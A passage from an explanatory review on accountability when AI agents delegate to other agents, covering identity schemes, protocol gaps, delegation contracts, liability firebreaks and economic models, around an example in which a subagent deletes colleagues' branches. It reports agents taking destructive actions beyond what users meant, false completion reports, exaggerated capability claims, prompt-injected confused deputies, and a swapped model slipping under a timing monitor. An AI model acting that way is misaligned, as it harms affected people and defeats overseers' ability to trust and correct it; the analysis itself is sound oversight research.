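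Ramil and colleagues proved three results under stated assumptions. An attacker without an agent's secret key has almost no chance of impersonating it. A digital wallet carries out an agent's action only if the owner has authorised it and hasn't revoked that authority. When an attacker secretly replaces the agent's model, detection is guaranteed only if the swap changes some monitored behaviour by more than a set amount.

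Their worked example shows how much depends on that condition. A trading agent normally responds in about 200 milliseconds, and a deviation of more than 45 milliseconds raises an alarm. When the response time reaches 280 milliseconds, the alarm alerts the owner, who revokes the agent's authority. A $50,000 trade is already pending, but large trades must wait about 13 minutes, so the revocation takes effect before the trade goes through. A malicious model that responded in 230 milliseconds wouldn't have set off this alarm.

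Ramil and colleagues didn't test the scheme in practice. It also covers only delegation from a person to an agent, so in the branch example it would record what the user authorised the orchestrator to do but not what the orchestrator passed on.

### What current products and standards provide

Otsuka and colleagues concluded in an April 2026 review that OAuth handles a single hand-over of authority well, but that no production-ready standard lets every service verify a longer chain. Google's agent communication protocol, A2A, lets a company publish a signed description of its agent. The signature shows who published the description but doesn't show whether it is accurate, and A2A leaves decisions about permissions to other systems.

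The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorisation optional, according to its *Authorization* (2025). Under a draft of the specification, tools that use the local connection should take credentials from their environment instead. Dantuluri and Sundi found that the July 2026 revision has real protections, including tokens that work with only one server, but that it doesn't narrow permissions at each hand-over between agents or record the chain of delegation.

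They found none of their eight required protections switched on by default in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents. They ran LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. Developers can add protections themselves, and none of the toolkits claims to be an authorisation system. Many developers seem to leave out even basic protections. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

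Otsuka and colleagues also cite a survey by Gravitee, a software vendor, in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities. Another 45.6% ran agents on shared keys. A vendor's survey is only a rough guide. But if ten agents share a key, nobody can tell from the service's log which of them deleted something.

Official standards are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026, but it contained no implementation guidance. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has received several drafts. One would give agents verifiable identities tied to their owners, but in April its security section still read "TODO Security". *InterSAGE* (2026) describes another draft, HDP, which would record a human's delegation in a chain of signatures.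 *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a separate proposal, would require services to check the whole delegation chain and ensure that no agent passes on more authority than it has.

In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether such frameworks would work at scale. Some components clearly do work at scale. Otsuka and colleagues report that the company Block uses cryptographic identities for its software together with OAuth in production. In August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi still couldn't find a standard that combined the components for delegation between agents.

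### Permission and intention

A valid credential shows that someone permitted an action, but not that they wanted it. If the subagent had held a proper credential to delete branches, every signature would have been genuine, and the record would have correctly traced the deletion to a user who never meant to touch colleagues' work. In a dispute, the record might make the user look more responsible than they were, because it would show that the user had granted authority but not how the orchestrator had misread the request.

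The same problem arises when a prompt injection turns an agent into a confused deputy. Otsuka and colleagues note that the agent's credentials stay valid during the attack, so the attacker's choice appears in the record as the user's.

Requests in ordinary language are also much vaguer than permission sets. South and colleagues note that "private emails", for example, could mean different things in different contexts. They suggest that a language model translate the user's instructions into formal rules for the user to approve. If a user wrote that an agent can edit the folders for one project but not financial folders, the model would list the folders in each group.

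In the branch cleanup, this step would have turned "old branches" into a list before anything was deleted. But the model can mistranslate, and South and colleagues acknowledge that a user may miss a subtle error in a long set of rules. Users who approve nearly every command without reading it may also approve a list of permissions without reading it. The method is most promising when the rules are short and the user approves them once for many tasks.

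Traceable records can also expose people who have done nothing wrong. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider could learn which services a person's agents use, and when. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. It suggests a trusted intermediary could hold the names and reveal them only when someone has good reason to ask, much as a vehicle registry connects a number plate to a driver. The freelancer could then learn who was behind the deletion without everyone on the server seeing whose agents were doing what.

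Cryptography can prove that a credential is valid without revealing its contents, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that the timing and pattern of checks can still reveal a lot. Investigators need to connect events across agents, while privacy depends on keeping those events separate, and Otsuka and colleagues know of no framework that achieves both. Records that nobody can alter are also hard to correct or erase, so Ramil and colleagues store only identifiers, public keys and hashes on the blockchain and keep sensitive details off it.

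Even a perfect record wouldn't guarantee compensation. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can prove who owns an agent but can't make the owner pay more for damage than was set aside in advance. The freelancer would know whom to ask for compensation but would still need a contract or a court to get it.

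## Can delegation contracts and liability rules keep someone answerable?

A perfect record of who delegated what would give the freelancer a name, but no promise of payment. Tomašev and colleagues want the parties to settle such questions before any work starts. Their framework, which Google DeepMind published in February 2026, treats each hand-over of work as a contract that states what counts as success, how to check it and who bears the loss if it fails. Four of its rules bear directly on accountability:

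- An agent may delegate a task only if someone can check the result. If nobody can, it must split the task further.
- Each agent checks the work of its own subagents and signs a report on it.
- Each agent answers to whoever assigned its task for the whole of that task, including the parts it passed on.
- At set points in a long chain, an agent must either accept liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human for renewed authority.

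### Delegating only what someone can check

Tomašev and colleagues call the rule about checking "contract-first decomposition". If a result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the assigning agent keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check, such as a set of software tests. It can also mark some pieces for people. The branch cleanup might split like this:

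| Piece | Possible check | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| List the remote branches, with the date and author of the latest change | Run the same query again | Subagent |
| Decide which branches nobody needs | Ask the people who use them | User and colleagues |
| Delete the branches on the agreed list | Compare the server with the list | Subagent |

This would probably have prevented the accident, because people would have decided which branches to delete, whereas in the original assignment the subagent guessed from the names. But the rule works only if the orchestrator notices that this decision has to be made. If it had defined success as "no branch with an old-looking name remains", the task would have been easy to check, and the deletion would have passed the check.

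Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, built a simple version of such a contract. In one example, a subagent must summarize a quarterly report in at most 300 words, include revenue figures, meet a deadline and stay within a budget of 6,000 tokens (the units of text that models process). If the subagent uses 8,200 tokens, the assigning side's software rejects the result but keeps the text for inspection. The software checks only the deadline and the budget. It can't test the success criteria, which are written as ordinary sentences, and it doesn't enforce the contract's limit on further delegation. A subagent that deleted the wrong branches would therefore pass if it met the deadline and stayed within budget.

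Some work cannot be divided into checkable pieces. An agent can verify that every paper in a literature review exists, but no test shows that the review covers the right papers. For subjective tasks, Tomašev and colleagues propose a dispute procedure. The agent that does the work puts down a deposit, and the task counts as successful unless the assigning agent challenges it within a set period. A panel of human experts or AI agents then rules on any challenge. If someone finds an error after that period, the agent that did the work loses reputation but may no longer owe anything.

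This procedure would serve the freelancer badly. Only the assigning agent can bring a challenge, and the orchestrator treated the job as successful. The challenge period might also expire while the freelancer was away on a long holiday.

### Signed reports and false vouching

A user can't inspect every subagent in a long chain. Suppose agent A assigns work to agent B, which assigns part of it to agent C. Under the framework, B monitors C and sends A a signed summary, for example that C completed its part with a quality score of 0.87. A checks B's own work and uses the summary to check that B verified C's work, but A doesn't monitor C directly.

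In the branch example, the subagent would sign a list of the branches it had deleted, and the orchestrator would sign a statement that it had compared the list with the assignment. The user would then receive these signed statements as well as a report that the job is done. But a signature only shows who made a statement, so the statement could still be false, and the orchestrator may have little reason to report that it chose a bad subagent.

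Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten code fixes that a coordinating agent on their own platform had reported as complete. For four of them, a search at the stated location didn't find the fix. Two were in a different file and one was in a different directory. The fourth was where they had searched, and they couldn't explain why the search failed. The study is therefore better evidence of inaccurate reports than of missing fixes, and ten claims are too few to estimate how often agents make false ones.

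To address false vouching, Tomašev and colleagues propose that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. A certificate would show that B is able to check C's work, but not that it did so this time. In *PCM* (2026), agents instead make their tool calls through a signing service that they can't control, and no agent holds a signing key. The recipient can then tell an action that the service observed from one that the agent only reported. Such a service could confirm which delete commands ran, but not whether anyone still needed the branches.

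Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, apply a similar idea to work that passes between companies. The company that hosts an agent signs each output the agent releases, and both companies sign each hand-over between them. An attacker who steals the second company's key still can't pretend that the first company assigned the work. In a test with a real language model, the prototype rejected a false claim of this kind and accepted all 30 genuine tasks. The records added about 42 milliseconds to tasks that otherwise took 771. Liu and Yu stress that a signed output may still be harmful. Their method fails if an attacker controls both companies' keys.

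Agents can also misstate their abilities to win work. Prakash simulated ten agents, three of which exaggerated their quality. An orchestrator's results averaged 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it always chose the agent with the highest claimed score, 0.68 when it chose at random, and 0.95 when it knew each agent's true quality. But relying on agents' claims was worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 variations, mostly when many agents exaggerated a lot. A small test with real Claude models gave similar results, except that using verified scores was no better than choosing at random.

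### Liability firebreaks

If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C's mistake causes a loss, A claims against B and B claims against C, as under the old legal rule on subagents. If one party can't pay, those above it may be left with the loss. Tomašev and colleagues also doubt that a user could reasonably audit an agent several hand-overs away.

They therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points that the contract fixes in advance. An agent that reaches one must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or halt until the human renews its authority. The system also keeps a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

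A firebreak in the branch cleanup obviously belongs just before the deletion, because the framework calls for stricter firebreaks for actions that can't be undone. The orchestrator might tell the user that it is about to delete 14 branches from the shared server, including six that other people changed this month. The user would very likely say no. If the orchestrator instead went ahead without asking, the user would no longer bear the loss.

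### Who stands behind the promise?

An orchestrator has no money and nobody can sue it, so its statement "I accept full liability" means nothing unless a person or company has agreed in advance to pay when their agent makes that promise.

Legal personhood for AI agents wouldn't remove the need for such a backer. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on two thousand years of non-human legal persons, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers. All have operated through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace.

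In the branch example, the company that supplies the orchestrator must be responsible for the promise to the user, because the user can't act as their own insurer and the supplier designed the hand-over that lost the user's meaning. If another company's agent accepts the cleanup, that company must answer for everything its agent passes on.

The employer should answer to the freelancer first, because it gave the agent access to the shared server, and then claim against the supplier. If the supplier's terms cap its liability at a year's subscription fees, it hasn't accepted full liability, even if its agent writes that it has. If the employer built the agent itself, accepting liability would only move the loss within one company, and the firebreak would be useful mainly because it makes the agent ask.

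*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that a person can be liable for negligently selecting an agent. Once that agent begins selecting other agents, a claim against the person is more likely to be for failing to supervise it.

The backer also needs enough money to cover the loss. Tomašev and colleagues suggest deposits and insurance, but their sample bid offers a deposit of about 50 cents on a five-dollar job. That might discourage spam, but it wouldn't compensate a freelancer for two weeks of lost work. *Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems* proposes strict liability for highly capable agents, with capital requirements modelled on Basel III, the international rules that require banks to hold capital against losses.

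Another option is to pay victims without asking who was at fault. D'Souza, in *New Report Explores Liability for Agentic AI*, reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation compared this approach with ordinary liability and with immunity for companies that adopt safeguards. A no-fault fund would suit the freelancer best, because they wouldn't have to trace the failure to a component. But the fund would give riskier suppliers little reason to prevent the next deletion unless they paid more into it.

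### When asking shifts the blame

Suppliers will usually prefer an agent that asks the user for approval over accepting liability themselves, because liability could be very expensive and asking costs them almost nothing. Whoever clicks "approve" then becomes easy to blame.

Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a moral crumple zone by adding people to a delegation chain merely to absorb liability. They also recognise that frequent approval requests lead people to approve without thinking. They propose letting routine work run without interruption and demanding more of the approver, such as a written justification, when a task is critical or uncertain.

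That should improve the decisions, but it leaves the supplier's incentive in place. A written justification could even make the approver look more responsible. It would be fairer if an approval covered only the effects stated in the request. If the orchestrator asked "Delete old branches?" without mentioning the shared server, the supplier would remain liable for the colleagues' loss. Suppliers would then have a reason to make their agents ask clear questions.

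### Safe Bilevel Delegation

In *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, Sun (2026) tries to calculate how much authority an agent should hand over to a subagent in each situation, expressed as a "delegation degree" between 0 and 1. At 0, the subagent only makes a recommendation, and at 1, it acts without review. In between, the system blends the subagent's choice with a default action.

The calculation has an inner and an outer level. The inner level chooses a subagent and a delegation degree for each task so as to minimise:

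λ × safety loss + (1 − λ) × efficiency loss

The safety loss is the expected share of delegation decisions that are unsafe, and the efficiency loss is the expected penalty for unfinished or poor work. The inner level must also keep the probability of a safe decision above a fixed minimum, such as 95%. The outer level trains a small neural network to set λ, the weight on safety, according to the situation. Sun intends λ to rise with risk, so that a hospital's system would delegate less when a patient is severely ill.

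The formula doesn't ensure this. The outer level minimises the same weighted sum as the inner one, so it can lower the sum by putting the weight on whichever loss is already smaller. When the safety loss is larger, that could reduce the weight on safety. The fixed minimum would still apply, but it doesn't depend on λ.

Sun also divides accountability along the chain. Each agent's share is the authority that reached it multiplied by the fraction it kept, and the last agent keeps everything it received. Suppose the user gives the orchestrator a delegation degree of 0.9, and the orchestrator gives the subagent 0.8:

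- orchestrator: 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18
- subagent: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Sun states that the shares add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.9, because the formula's total always equals the first delegation degree. The missing 0.1 would naturally belong to the user, who kept that much authority.

A more serious problem is that the largest share goes to the subagent, which had the least information and has no money. An orchestrator that delegated everything would have no share. Under Tomašev and colleagues' rule, by contrast, the orchestrator stays answerable for all the work it delegates. Sun's shares may describe who made the decision, but they are a poor guide to who should be liable for it.

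Sun also proves that no single agent carries all the accountability if every delegation degree is below 1. But in this example, the proof guarantees only that no agent carries more than 99%.

The safety guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Someone must already have specified which delegations are safe, and any mixture of two acceptable policies must also be acceptable. The inner problem must have a smooth, bowl-shaped loss so that the algorithm can move steadily towards the single best policy. Sun acknowledges that the loss may not have this shape for deep neural networks. The main theorem is that putting more weight on safety never makes the chosen policy less safe, but one of its assumptions, that more weight never increases the safety loss, is nearly the same claim.

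Even if the assumptions held, the method would be hard to apply to the branches, because a system can blend two investment portfolios but can't delete 80% of a branch. Sun's suggestion to send a task to a human reviewer when the delegation degree falls below a threshold would work better, but someone would still have to classify deleting colleagues' branches as unsafe beforehand. The method also doesn't cover a subagent that carries out a safely delegated task in an unsafe way.

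### Why developers may split work too finely

*The Price of Over-Delegation* (Hoshino, 2026) models how liability affects the number of hand-overs. The model is a Stackelberg game in which a regulator first sets the share of liability that developers bear, and the developers then decide where to divide a sequence of steps between agents. Each hand-over can lose context, make auditing harder and blur who is responsible, and some of that harm falls on people other than the developers.

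Hoshino's over-fragmentation theorem states that if developers bear less than the full cost that hand-overs impose on others, they will split the work more finely than is best for society. Like a factory that pollutes a river, the developer receives the benefit of an extra hand-over, such as faster work, but bears only part of the cost, so it keeps adding hand-overs after they stop being worthwhile overall.

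The numbers in this example are invented and don't come from Hoshino. Suppose five successive hand-overs in a workflow bring benefits of $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. Each one causes $5 of harm to other people, and the developer keeps adding hand-overs as long as the benefit of the next one covers its cost to the developer.

| Developer's share of the harm | Its cost per hand-over | Hand-overs it chooses | Total benefit | Total harm | Net benefit to society |
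|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.00 | 3 | $24 | $15 | $9 |
| 50% | $2.50 | 4 | $28 | $20 | $8 |
| 25% | $1.25 | 5 | $30 | $25 | $5 |

A developer that bore 90% of the harm would still choose three hand-overs, because it can't add a fraction of a hand-over. Hoshino also analyses a continuous version of the model, in which the developer's choice doesn't move in whole steps.

Full liability isn't always the best policy, because enforcing it costs money. In the example, raising the developer's share from 25% to 50% gains society $3, but raising it from 50% to 100% gains only another $1. If each increase cost $2 to enforce, a regulator should stop at 50%. Hoshino also finds that under the best policy, the remaining loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost would cut the loss to about a quarter.

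Under contract-first decomposition, agents keep splitting tasks until someone can check each piece. This need not conflict with the theorem, because one agent can complete several pieces in turn and have each one checked without an extra hand-over. Tomašev and colleagues also exempt short, low-stakes tasks from their framework, because the overhead could exceed the value of the work.

Too few hand-overs can also be a mistake. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models an agent that makes more errors as its context fills up, so passing work to a fresh agent can be worthwhile despite the loss at the hand-over. In the model, the best number of steps per agent is the square root of the ratio of the loss from a hand-over to the loss from a fuller context. In its ledger example, each agent should process about four or five transactions before handing over.

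Hoshino's model assumes that developers bear the liability the law assigns them. If nobody notices the harm or can trace it, they bear less. Developers also don't directly choose every delegation, since Claude decides during a task when to start subagents. Liability could still lead them to cap the number of subagents or train models to use fewer.

### When skipping a check is cheaper

Developers also have a reason to skip checks whose benefits go to other people. Suppose a check costs $1 per job and prevents a $5,000 loss in one job out of 1,000, which saves $5 per job on average. A developer that bears the whole loss will pay for the check. If it bears only 10% of the loss, the $1 check saves it only 50 cents on average.

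Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to make this worse, because agents that skip expensive checks can offer lower prices and faster work. They also worry that safety could become too expensive for poorer users. They suggest cheaper service for routine tasks, a minimum level of reliability for everyone, and compulsory checks for work such as financial transactions and handling health data. Someone would have to enforce these rules, and a supplier could satisfy a badly written one with a cheap test that misses the danger.

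The burden of keeping records is a weaker excuse, since Liu and Yu's signatures added only about 5% to the time a task took. Checking whether the work was right is usually a much greater burden, especially when it means asking people.

### What exists beyond the proposals

Tomašev and colleagues present a framework but no experiments, and the common standards for agents didn't support the framework when it was published. Under Google's A2A protocol, an agent could mark a task as completed and the other side would accept this without verification. The protocol had no standard place to attach a proof or a chain of signatures. AP2, a payment protocol, let a user sign a spending limit for an agent, but it couldn't withhold payment until someone had checked the work. Tomašev and colleagues sketch example additions to these protocols.

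Parts of the wider programme have working code:

| Proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation contracts | Prakash's software checks deadlines and budgets | Automatic checks of whether the work succeeded |
| Signed outputs and hand-overs | Liu and Yu's prototype, which they tested locally and on Amazon's cloud | Evidence that the signed work is correct |
| Stopping to ask a human | Claude Code does this after repeated blocked actions | A link to liability |
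| Liability firebreaks | A written proposal | A supplier that accepts liability, and any test |
| Safe Bilevel Delegation | Mathematical arguments and a plan for experiments | Experimental results |
| A liability share for hand-overs | Hoshino's mathematical model | Evidence of how real developers respond |

Anthropic's instructions to its supervising model are close to a firebreak for the branch deletion, because they say that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches in bulk. But the instructions wouldn't commit Anthropic to paying for the loss if the supervising model let the command through.

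A supplier could offer a simple firebreak without new technology by promising in its terms to pay for irreversible damage its agents cause without a specific approval. Outsiders would still need records of what the user had approved. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every hand-over between agents, showing which agent acted, its instructions and its output.
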